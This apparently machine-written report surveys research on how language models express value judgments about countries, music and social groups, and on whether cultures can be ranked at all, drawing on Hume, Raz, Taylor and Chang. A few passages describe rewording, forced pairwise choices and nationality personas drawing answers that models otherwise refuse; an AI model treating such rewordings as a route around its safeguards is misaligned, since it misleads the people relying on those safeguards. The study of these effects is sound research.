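# Value judgments in language model outputs about cultures and social groups, and how they can be measured

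## What a value judgment by a language model is

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them for facts and for opinions on matters that facts can't settle, such as which country has the better music or the smarter people. An answer to such a question is a value judgment, which is a statement or choice that treats something as better or worse rather than describing it.

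In *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, to rate the music of different countries. One prompt ended with "Agreeableness of music region: Denmark". It told the model to rate the country relative to all other inhabited places on Earth and to reply only with a number, in the form "My answer is X.X." Both models gave numbers, although nobody has ever measured the agreeableness of Danish music and Kruspe calls the whole task "not well-posed". The scores were high for Western countries, especially the United States, and much lower for Asian and African ones.

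### How a model comes to give an answer, or to refuse one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If reviews, travel writing and forum posts praise one country's music more often than another's, the model becomes more likely to follow the first country's name with praise, and presumably with a high score. No particular person holds the resulting opinion. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, call it a "voice from nowhere", because the model learns from many authors' writing as if it were a single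 anonymous text.

A base model is awkward to use. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur in real documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model can already continue text in the voice of many different characters, and that post-training mostly brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, summarises the argument in *The persona selection model* and compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose beliefs one can discuss although he isn't real. The comparison is convenient for discussing a model's "opinions" because it leaves open whether the software itself has any. Anthropic is less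 sure how complete the theory is, or whether it will still hold after longer and heavier post-training.

Post-training changes the opinions a language model expresses as well as its style. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of three open models on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center poll of Americans. In every comparison, the base version came closer to the spread of human answers, while the post-trained version kept giving much the same reply. The direction of the change varies between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) covers conflicts between what a culture expects and what an individual prefers, and found that post-training moved a Llama model towards the individual's preference and DeepSeek and Mistral models towards the culture's expectations.

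A language model also produces refusals, which are replies that decline to give the requested answer. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and training has made refusals likely after certain kinds of question. Whether one appears therefore depends on the question's wording, and more training can remove refusals. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), several small models failed to give valid answers to survey questions, mostly on subjects such as homosexuality, prostitution and abortion, and fine-tuning on survey answers eliminated those failures. Companies may also add separate filters that block some of a model's inputs and outputs.

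This explains why a question can draw a value judgment in one form and not in another. Kruspe found that content filters usually blocked the direct question of which country has the best music but allowed ratings of one country at a time. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked ChatGPT an open question about which country is the best in the world and got a long reply that discussed several criteria without choosing a winner. Every country it listed was rich, and most were Western. When they offered two countries and added "You have to pick one", ChatGPT usually named one. ChatGPT also declines to say which American state has the laziest people, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported of the same project, but it answers when given two states at a time.

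About 16% of the country comparisons still ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on stupidity, ugliness and laziness, and least common on matters like safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that this pattern comes from the human raters in post-training, who would have marked down insults to people and objected less to judgments about a country's politics. They could not check this from outside the company.

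Assigning a model an identity can also get it to answer a question it otherwise refuses. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of beliefs in many countries, to 20 models. Five of them refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, on all 20 attempts. When the prompt assigned them Chinese or American nationality, three of the five (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) gave usable answers throughout. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model has no leaning, since the same model may give a verdict when someone rephrases the question.

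### Describing a group, judging it, and sharing its values

"Most people in this country disapprove of divorce" is a description, and a survey can show whether it is true. A wrong description can be insulting, but a better survey would correct it. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests descriptions of this kind from four current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It compares where the models place 40 countries on ten World Values Survey indicators with where the survey data place them. The models did well on where countries stand but badly on how they have changed.

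"This country's people are smarter" and "its music is more agreeable" are value judgments. A poll of the country's residents can't settle them. It is a separate question whether anything could serve as ground truth, an independent standard for marking such answers right or wrong.

A model's answers can also reflect a group's values without mentioning the group. When asked whether divorce is justifiable, for example, a model may give an answer similar to the one that Swedes, or Egyptians, tend to give. Most research on "cultural bias" in language models is about this resemblance, and its findings are easily mistaken for findings about value judgments of groups.

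Haslett and colleagues give the most striking example. They took ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones, and had each rate 19 actions, among them divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The human side of the comparison was 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. They first rescaled each set of ratings to an average of zero and a common spread, so that a mere habit of giving high numbers dropped out. They then treated the 19 ratings as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between a model's vector $a$ and a person's vector $b$,

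$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. (With ratings centred on zero, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient.)

Every model's answers were more like the Americans' than the Chinese respondents'. Similarity to the Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower on average, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China, even though the Chinese government requires domestic models to embody socialist values. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, narrowed the gap slightly. A second questionnaire, on moral intuitions, gave the same overall result. Much of the gap on the World Values Survey came from a few items. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

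This probably doesn't make the models American in any strong sense. A comparison with two countries can only show which is nearer, and a model might be far from both. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in one space of ten basic values, such as tradition, power and self-direction. The models clustered at the edge of the human range or beyond it, and most were farther from their closest country than any two countries in the survey were from each other. Individual answers varied a good deal around a stable centre. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which covers ten models and 11 languages, reports that answers lean towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, whatever the model's origin. It describes the answers as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social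 tolerance.

A model can also resemble a population by accident because of how it uses a scale. One Chinese-made model in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) answered 7 on a ten-point question for nearly all of the 63 invented people it was told to impersonate. The American average on that question is 6.7 and the Chinese average is 2.8, so the model looks American there only because it gave almost everyone the same answer. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that the same model, given the same survey questions, ranked countries in the opposite order when the format of the answer scale changed. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) objects that earlier studies treat each question as independent and ignore whether a model's answers are related across questions the way people's answers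 are. In the Haslett data, the lean away from Chinese survey answers looks well supported, but the label "American values" is less so.

The resemblance also appears outside questionnaires. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that the parents oppose, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, with the widest gap for Nigeria, at 1.85. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. The exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight, because each dilemma is compared with a single survey question rescaled to five points, and a 3 for advice may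 not mean the same as a 3 for attitudes to divorce. This mismatch is less likely to explain the differences between countries.

Sharing a group's values is different from judging the group. A model could answer every question about family life as a Dutch respondent would and still rank Dutch cooking last in the world, or share few values with Nigerians and still rate Nigerian music above all other. Shared values may well influence a model's judgments, as they do people's, but that needs separate evidence. From here on, this report is about judgments.

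### Stated judgments and implicit stances

A model makes a stated judgment when it gives a score or names one of two countries. An implicit stance is a consistent lean for or against a group that appears in a model's choices or wording but is never stated. When Kruspe asked models for the hundred best singers or bands, they named almost nobody from Africa or Asia, though they made no claim about either continent.

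Post-training can correct stated judgments more easily than a bias that shows up only across a thousand replies, because a rater can spot an insult in a single reply but not a bias of that kind. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. They gave it the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and asked for the social rules that each story implied. Annotators with ties to those countries rated the model's rules about as accurate as rules written by people, but more generic and less stereotypical. When the researchers instead asked the model how far people from a given country would agree with a rule, the stereotypes returned. Liu and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hide stereotypes without removing them, which seems right for this model. However, these stereotypes were inaccurate predictions of what Iranians or Indians believe, and an inaccurate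 description of a group does not by itself rank that group below another.

Researchers look for judgments and stances in several ways. Some ask the model for a score on a numerical scale or make it choose between two options, and others repeat such questions in new wording to see whether the answers stay the same. Some read what a model writes without being asked for a judgment, or change only the cue to a person's group in a prompt and compare the two replies. Others trace a model's leanings back through its training data and internals, or give it a practical task, such as scoring or hiring, and check whether those leanings affect the result.

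### Why the matter has practical weight

People have always ranked each other's countries, and a music critic with a low opinion of everything outside Europe does limited harm, because readers can find another critic. A language model reaches far more people. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. They do not all get the same words, but they use the same few models, so a bias in one model affects everyone who uses it. When Kerche and colleagues repeated a question in their tests, they got the same answer 97% of the time.

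The lean is also hard for any one user to see. Someone who asks whether Germany or Brazil has the better bread gets the name of one country, which looks like an answer about bread. To find the pattern, Kerche and colleagues had to ask the model to compare every pair of 197 countries in both orders, which takes 38,612 questions for a single topic.

OpenAI disputes that such tests show much. A spokesperson told Axios, for *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), that ChatGPT is designed to avoid endorsing stereotypes, and that forced choices put to older models reflect neither typical use nor current behaviour. The objection has some merit, since the study tested GPT-4o-mini in the spring of 2025, and few people ask for a one-word answer about which country smells worse. But it addresses only cases where a user asks for a judgment. Kruspe is worried about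 recommendation systems and help with writing about culture, where a model that rates a country's music poorly would fail to suggest some of its songs, and listeners would have no reason to suspect a judgment.

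## The theory: whether a culture, a people or an art form can be rated

Nobody can mark a model's answer right or wrong without knowing what would make it right. "Country A has more people than country B" is true if a count of residents is higher for A. "Country A has better music than country B" has the same grammar, but it isn't obvious what to count, which is why Kruspe called the rating task ill-posed.

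Part of the difficulty is that a claim like "this culture is better than that one" is incomplete. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. Someone who hears that Mozart is better than Michelangelo can't tell what is being claimed until they know whether the subject is creativity, chess or spelling. "Better music" is more specific, but not by much, since it could refer to skill, listeners' pleasure or influence on other musicians. Chang allows the covering consideration to be just a list of considerations, so her requirement is easy to meet, but anyone who prompts a model for only a number leaves the choice of list to the model.

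A rating of music could be based on a measurable quantity, the opinion of the average listener, the verdict of experts, or the standards of the music's own tradition. There may also be no valid basis for such a rating.

### A measurable proxy: the case of musical complexity

A researcher who can't measure how good a country's music is may instead measure a proxy, meaning something related to its quality. Musical complexity is an appealing proxy because it seems to be a property of the notes rather than the listener, but it has several reasonable definitions.

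Take two invented traditions. In the first, one person sings alone, one note per beat, and uses seven pitches equally often. In the second, four people sing together at the same speed, and each of them uses only four pitches, again equally often. A standard measure of unpredictability is Shannon entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of notes that have pitch $i$. If each note is independent of the one before (which is false of real melodies, but keeps the sums short), the solo singer produces $\log_2 7\approx 2.81$ bits per note and each of the four singers produces $\log_2 4=2$.

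| Definition of complexity | Solo tradition | Four-voice tradition | More complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices sounding at once | 1 | 4 | Four-voice |
| Bits per note in a single voice | 2.81 | 2 | Solo |
| Bits per beat, if the four voices move independently | 2.81 | 8 | Four-voice |
| Bits per beat, if the four voices move in parallel | 2.81 | 2 | Solo |

Counting voices ranks the four singers above the soloist, but measuring a single melody reverses the order. Measuring everything that sounds on a beat can give either order, depending on how the four singers coordinate.

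Real music has the same problem. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* compares 5,242 songs from around the world. Songs from societies that speak Sino-Tibetan languages, such as Burmese, tend to be more ornamented, while songs from societies that speak Atlantic-Congo languages, a large African family, tend to have more regular rhythms. If complexity means ornament, the Sino-Tibetan songs rank higher. The Atlantic-Congo songs would also rank lower if complexity means unpredictability, but they might rank higher if it includes how many different patterns performers play or sing together, because a regular beat helps them fit those patterns together. The two groups of songs overlap, and songs from a single society differ widely, so a country's score would depend on which songs the researcher picked.

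The choice of baseline also matters. In *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity*, Passmore and Savage (2023) used 37 coded features of style to look for unusual songs among almost 6,000 from more than 1,000 societies. They counted a song as unusual if its features were rare in its own region. Taking European music as the norm would produce a very different list, and they point out that earlier attempts to define unusual music were often Eurocentric in this way. People also disagree about what counts as music. *Musicality in human vocal communication* explains that the Igbo word *nkwa* covers dancing as well as singing and playing instruments, so a formula that measures only sound would score part of an *nkwa* performance as if it were the whole.

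Even if everyone agreed on one definition of complexity, it wouldn't measure quality. Many great songs are simple and many elaborate ones are dull, so going from "more complex" to "better" requires a value judgment, which the proxy was supposed to avoid. Museum counts and export earnings have the same weakness as measures of a country's art. They still have uses, since anyone can check a claim like "Country A has more museums per head", but that claim doesn't establish whose art is better.

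### Average opinion, and how far people agree

Another possible way to rate music is to ask people, but the result depends on who is asked. If everyone in the world voted for the music they grew up with, India would come first and China second because they have the most people, whatever their music sounded like. Barring people from voting for their own country would remove that advantage but favor countries whose music reaches foreign listeners. How much these advantages matter depends on whether people share musical preferences regardless of upbringing.

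McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, tested the best-known candidate for a shared preference. Western listeners hear some combinations of notes as pleasant, or consonant, and others as unpleasant, or dissonant, and scientists have commonly assumed that this response is biological. The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon whose own music has no harmony. In the first study, 64 Tsimane' in a village with no electricity or road rated the pleasantness of sounds on a four-point scale, as did 26 people in a Bolivian town, 24 in the capital and 48 in the United States. The Americans strongly preferred consonant chords, especially the musicians. The Bolivians in the town and the capital preferred them less strongly, and the Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally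 pleasant.

A null result like that could mean that the participants misunderstood the task or couldn't hear the difference, so the researchers checked for both. The Tsimane' preferred recordings of laughter to gasps about as much as the other groups did. In a second study, with 50 Tsimane' and 47 American musicians, the Tsimane' were worse than the Americans at telling whether a sound contained mistuned components, but they did well above chance, and even the best of them were indifferent to dissonance. The researchers also layered recordings of Tsimane' songs to create harmonies. The Americans, who had never heard such songs, preferred the consonant versions, while the Tsimane' had no preference. The groups therefore seem to differ in taste rather than hearing.

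All the groups did, however, prefer smooth sounds to rough ones, where roughness is the beating that occurs when two tones are very close in frequency. This shared preference gives little basis for ranking nations, since McDermott and colleagues suspect that musical sounds are seldom very rough in practice.

Other research has found more common ground. *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* reviews evidence that people can understand music from unfamiliar cultures, that infants respond to foreign songs and that certain rhythms occur across many societies. *Melodic Universals Emerge or Are Sustained Through Cultural Evolution* distinguishes absolute universals, which have no exceptions, from statistical ones, which can arise when culture amplifies small biases in human cognition. But these findings are mostly about shared features, and a feature that every country's music has can't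 be used to rank one country above another. A ranking based on shared taste would need a feature that everybody likes and that some countries' music has more of. Consonance was once a candidate, but the Tsimane' don't prefer it to dissonance.

In the Bolivian results, the preference for consonance grew with presumed exposure to Western music, from the village to the towns to the United States. This suggests that a worldwide average of musical preferences would partly measure how widely each culture's music has spread.

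### Hume's qualified judges

An average counts every opinion equally. Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that this is a mistake. He accepts that beauty exists only in the mind, but not that every reaction to an object is therefore right. Nobody, he says, takes seriously a reader who ranks Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton, any more than a person who says that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thinks certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please, and some people are better at detecting them.

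Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other finds it good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, the true standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have this delicacy, good sense, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and minds free of prejudice.

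This is a better answer than the average, and it may be good enough for two recordings of the same symphony. Comparing countries is harder, because a critic qualified to compare Danish with Ghanaian music would need long practice in both. Hume adds that the critic must judge a work from the position of the audience it was made for. Some people can do this for two or three traditions, but nobody can do it for nearly 200 countries.

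Hume also admits that even perfect critics would sometimes disagree. One cause is temperament. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. The other cause is "the particular manners and opinions of our age and country". Where neither side is at fault, he writes, "we seek in vain for a standard". Many differences in national preference seem to be of this kind, so even on Hume's theory there may be no answer to which country has the better music.

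Hume's theory also depends on identifying good critics, which he calls a question of fact and thinks people manage soon enough. His own essay gives reason to doubt this. He tells critics to clear their minds of prejudice, yet he picks "a peasant or Indian" as his example of someone who would admire a crude painting and dismisses the Koran as a "wild and absurd performance". His evidence that great art is eventually recognised is that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London, but Homer was on the curriculum in all four cities. Scholars also disagree about the theory itself, partly because of Hume's archaic vocabulary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes. One important question is whether the critics' verdict makes a work good or is only evidence that it is. The wine story suggests that the verdict is evidence, since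 the key was in the cask before anyone tasted the wine. It is hard to say what would correspond to the key when critics judge a nation's music.

### Standards that belong to a tradition

In his lectures *The Practice of Value*, Joseph Raz starts from how people ordinarily judge things. They ask whether something was a good party, or whether someone is a good father, and they judge by the standards for parties or fathers. A good lecture has value because it succeeds as a lecture, and an opera succeeds partly by joining words and music so that each adds to the other. Raz calls this genre-based evaluation and thinks it applies far beyond the arts.

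On this account the standards have a history, since excellence in opera, like opera itself, came into being at a certain time through certain social practices. Raz finds it odd to suppose that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed. He also holds that a practice is necessary for some values to exist but isn't sufficient, and that critics, including outsiders, may use every argument and fact they have to conclude that a practice sustains nothing worthwhile.

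Genre standards make many comparisons meaningful. One raga performance can be better than another, and a listener who knows the tradition can say why. The standards also apply to works that don't fit neatly into one genre. Raz's example is Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, which readers judge by its relation to both the novel and reportage. But the theory provides no standard for comparing "the music of India" with "the music of Germany", because each country has dozens of genres, and success in one isn't judged by the standards of another. As a value pluralist, Raz also thinks that there are many distinct values that no single person or society can realise together. It follows, he says, that individuals and societies can't be ranked by the kind of value they exemplify.

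Raz lists the value of persons among the values that don't depend on any social practice. An opera can be judged by the standards of its genre, but there is no genre of which Danes and Ghanaians are more or less successful examples, so there are no such standards for deciding which people is worth more. The question of which people is smarter looks more factual because psychologists can compare test scores, but scores are another proxy, and they also reflect schooling and familiarity with tests.

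### Cultural relativism and its difficulties

A relativist would say that each culture's standards apply only to that culture. The classic text is the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which went to the United Nations while a commission there was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote it, and the association's journal printed it under the executive board's name. But the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) says he wrote it in a personal capacity and that it was only later taken for something like an official position.

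Herskovits argued that people absorb the values of their own group so thoroughly that they can hardly avoid thinking their way of life is best. Europeans and Americans had acted on this ordinary preference by conquering other peoples, which they justified as the "white man's burden". He set out three principles. First, people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. Second, respect for differences has scientific support, because "no technique of qualitatively evaluating cultures has been discovered". Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from.

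If the third principle is true, the claim "country A has better music than country B" is true by some cultures' standards and false by others', with no answer that holds for everyone. This relativism fits the evidence on consonance fairly well, but as a general theory it faces some old objections.

The first objection is to inferring respect for cultures from the lack of a technique for evaluating them. If nobody can evaluate cultures, nobody can show that they deserve respect either, and the proper conclusion would be to make no judgment. Another objection is that the argument applies to itself. Herskovits wanted "world-wide standards of freedom and justice", built on the principle that people are free when they live as their society defines freedom. A society that values conquest has no reason of its own to accept this principle. Herskovits saw the problem and suggested that where a state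 oppresses its citizens or attacks its neighbours, people could appeal to deeper values in its culture. But this assumes that the deeper values are always the decent ones. Raz similarly objects that relativism leaves too little basis for criticising what other societies believe.

The text also contains a ranking. Herskovits wrote that cultures differ in complexity and "richness of content", and attributed these differences to history, not biology. He clearly meant to refute racism, but "richness" is hardly a neutral word. Even complexity can't be used to rank cultures until someone defines it, as the two invented singing traditions show.

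The American Anthropological Association has changed its position. In a 1999 declaration, it accepted a responsibility to protest when any culture or society denies people the full realisation of their humanity, and took the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline. In its 2020 statement, it describes human rights as inherent in human existence, while still holding that their meaning varies with context. So the profession most associated with relativism now makes some judgments across cultures. But a person can consistently be a universalist about torture and a relativist about music.

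Relativism also poses a problem for critics of language models. The models Kruspe tested gave African and Asian music low scores, and most readers will think those scores unfair. But if no standard applies across cultures, it is hard to say what a fair score would be.

### Taylor: a presumption of worth

In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1992) argues that some supporters of multicultural teaching made two inconsistent claims. Supporters said that traditional university reading lists were full of European men because the people who chose them were prejudiced. Some of them also said that all judgments of worth are exercises of power. Taylor replies that if judgments of worth only express likes and dislikes, no judgment of inferiority can be unjustified, including the judgments these supporters were complaining about.

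Taylor argues that we should start by presuming that a culture has something important to offer everyone if it has shaped whole societies over a long time. He thinks it would be arrogant to rule this out before studying the culture. But the presumption is only a hypothesis, and study has to confirm it. Nobody can demand a favourable verdict as a right, just as they can't demand the finding that the earth is round. Taylor also doesn't presume that every art form within a culture has equal worth, or that a culture never goes through a period of decline.

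The study Taylor has in mind is demanding. A listener who approaches a raga with the expectations of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* will "forever" miss the point. They have to learn a new idea of what makes music good, and then a vocabulary that can describe both ideas. Taylor calls this a "fusion of horizons", a term he borrows from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. The Americans who preferred consonant versions of Tsimane' songs had not done this, so they judged by the standards they already had, as nearly everyone would in a short experiment.

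Taylor thinks praising a culture without studying it is no better. He considers such praise condescending, because the person giving it doesn't mean it as a judgment, and ethnocentric, because it values others for resembling us. He cites a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow, that we will read the Zulu Tolstoy when he comes along. The remark implies that Zulu excellence must look like a Russian novel and that the Zulus have yet to achieve it.

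A language model that gives low marks to music that rarely appears in its training text does not apply Taylor's presumption of equal worth. But training the model to give every country the same high score would produce the kind of favourable judgment on demand that Taylor objects to. He does not object to claims that one civilisation is ahead in a definite respect, such as natural science. If cultures contribute different things, some must be ahead in some things.

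Taylor justifies the presumption by saying it is reasonable to suppose that a culture which gave meaning to many different people over a long time contains something admirable. This justification is the weak point, since a sceptic could answer that cultures also last because of armies or isolation. Taylor concedes that there may be much to "abhor and reject" alongside the admirable part. The claim that there is *something* of worth is modest enough to withstand the objection, but for the same reason it can't support a ranking. He says we are very far from the point where the relative worth of cultures might be evident.

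### Why a single number may be the wrong kind of answer

The comparison might still have an answer that nobody can know, but work on incommensurable values gives a reason to doubt that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them both, and incomparable if no positive relation such as "better than" or "equally good" holds between them. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although they had no common unit for the two lengths. So two things can be ranked even if they can't be scored on a common scale.

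Chang's main argument is against the common assumption that two comparable things must be equal if neither is better. Suppose someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant version of the tea would be better than the original tea, but it may still not be better than the coffee. In that case, the coffee and the original tea were not equal, because if they had been, the improvement would have made the tea better than the coffee.

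Let $A$ be the tea, $A^+$ the improved tea and $B$ the coffee, and let $u$ assign each a score. Since neither $A$ nor $B$ is better, $u(A)=u(B)$. Since $A^+$ is better than $A$, $u(A^+)>u(A)$. Together these give $u(A^+)>u(B)$, which contradicts the judgment that $A^+$ is not better than $B$, so no assignment of single numbers can reproduce all three judgments.

Philosophers disagree about what this pattern means. One view is that one drink is better or the two are equal, and the person doesn't know which. Chang chose the example to make this view hard to defend, since someone who has tasted both drinks seems to know everything relevant to which tastes better to them. Raz had earlier concluded that such things are incomparable. John Broome thinks that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and that these are borderline cases.

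Chang argues that the two are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is clearly more creative. Chang holds that a tiny change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. The argument resembles the puzzle about how many grains make a heap, where small, seemingly harmless steps lead to a false conclusion. Chang says the resemblance is superficial. Others, including Andersson (2016) in *Parity and Comparability*, have challenged the argument.

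Ratings are unreliable whichever of these views is right. If two musical traditions are on a par, incomparable, or a borderline case, scores out of ten will misdescribe them, because two scores can only be equal or one higher than the other. A forced choice will too, because it doesn't allow ties and so makes the model rank one above the other whether or not either is better. On the ignorance view, there is a correct order, but someone reading the scores can't check whether they match it.

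The Talentlessi case also shows that comparisons at the extremes are usually easy. A superb performance in one tradition is better than an incompetent one in another, and a model that refused to say so would be too cautious. Whole national traditions are difficult to compare because they are almost never at the extremes.

### Construct validity, or what a rating measures

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought their methods to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). A researcher who wants to measure socioeconomic status may record income, but the assumption that income reflects status can be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several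 tests, including whether the measurement covers all the relevant parts of the construct, agrees with other measurements of the same thing, avoids picking up something else, and predicts what it should.

In 2025, Wallach and colleagues extended the approach to evaluations of generative AI. They distinguish between a broad idea, the precise definition a researcher adopts for it, the instrument used to measure it, and the resulting scores. Many disputes about "cultural bias" are about the definition, although people argue about the scores. In the complexity example, each row of the table is a different definition, so better instruments would not make the rows agree.

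Tests of cultural *description* have a ground truth, and validity is hard to achieve even there. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten models to answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries, and compared the answers with survey averages on six dimensions. India had one of the closest matches. The researchers realised that this was an accident: the models gave middling answers for every country, and India's scores happen to lie near the middle. They therefore divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country:

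$$\text{deviation ratio}=\frac{\text{country's distance from the global average}}{\text{models' distance from the country}}.$$

The United States scored highest, at 1.99, and Bangladesh lowest, at 0.59. Sukiennik and colleagues don't compare these ratios with those of a program that gives the global average as its answer for every country. Such a program would score about 1 each time, if both distances are calculated in the same way. Fifteen of the 20 countries fall below 1, so for most countries the role-playing models did worse than that program would. Even a perfect score for Bangladesh would not show whether its culture is good.

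The survey averages are also a proxy. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and found that many treat a country as a single culture, treat one annotator as its representative, or assume agreement where people disagree. Nigerians disagree about the music of Nigeria at least as much as they disagree about marriage.

By these standards, a model's rating of a country's music fails as a measurement of the music. Musical quality has no agreed definition, the rating can't be checked against anything independent, and there is a good chance that it reflects how much English-language praise was in the model's training data. The rating can still be sound evidence about the model. If a model gives Denmark 8.1 and Ghana 5.4, it tends to score Denmark higher under that prompt, whether or not Danish music deserves it. Similarly, a reader who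 has never eaten at the restaurants a critic reviews can still discover that the critic gives lower ratings to those without tablecloths.

Measuring a model's tendencies instead of rating cultures themselves does not guarantee validity. A test may show that a model favours Denmark under one prompt, but people usually want to claim that the model generally favours or disfavours a group. To support that claim, the preference has to persist when the prompt is reworded, agree with what the model does in other tasks, and not come from something unrelated, such as a tendency to choose the number eight. If bias means departure from a correct answer, a lean in the scores is not necessarily a bias, because there may be no correct answer. The lean may still be objectionable if the model has no basis for it, applies it inconsistently, or does harm by acting on it.

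### What a model could defensibly answer

A model should refuse to say which people are worth more, but refusal is less convincing when the question is about music. If the comparison has no answer, explaining why would be more useful than refusing. A model that declines to compare countries but gives each one a score when asked separately has still made the judgment.

A language model can report other people's ratings. "In this poll, listeners in these countries preferred X" is a description that can be true or false, provided that the model names the poll and the poll exists. Without the attribution, the model presents some group's opinion as a fact about music.

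A model can also rank on named criteria. This meets Chang's requirement and lets the user disagree with the criteria instead of the conclusion. But the choice of criteria can decide the ranking before anyone looks up the figures, as it does when the criteria are conservatories, symphony orchestras and Grammy awards.

The last option is an opinion that the model labels as its own. People often give such opinions without objection. A model's opinion is odder because the model has not heard music in the ordinary sense and draws on what many other people have written. Hume would not count it as a qualified judge, even though its training data contains more criticism than any human critic has read. The label is also easily lost when the answer has to be a single number or a country's name.

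Company policy mostly favours the two middle courses. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, ask for an objective point of view by default. On questions with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, give them attention in proportion to their support, and keep its own editorial judgment to a minimum. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also asks for balanced information on contested questions, and asks Claude to be reticent about its own opinions on divisive political and social issues. Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

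Both companies evidently had politics and morality in mind more than music or bread. Under either policy, a model asked whose music is better would ideally write a few paragraphs on different traditions and what their listeners value in them. Neither policy settles what a model should do when asked for only a number, which leaves no room for perspectives, criteria or a label.

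## Direct rating experiments

The simplest way to find out how a language model ranks cultures is to ask it to score them. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, where they asked five models to score places and their residents. Kruspe later adapted their prompt for music.

### Scoring places and their residents

The prompt opens with the instruction that Kruspe reused, which is to rate a place relative to all other inhabited places. It then gives the coordinates, the address, a list of nearby places, and a topic with a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Given an address in midtown Manhattan and the topic of population density, GPT-4 Turbo answered 9.5. Without the opening instructions, the models rarely gave an answer.

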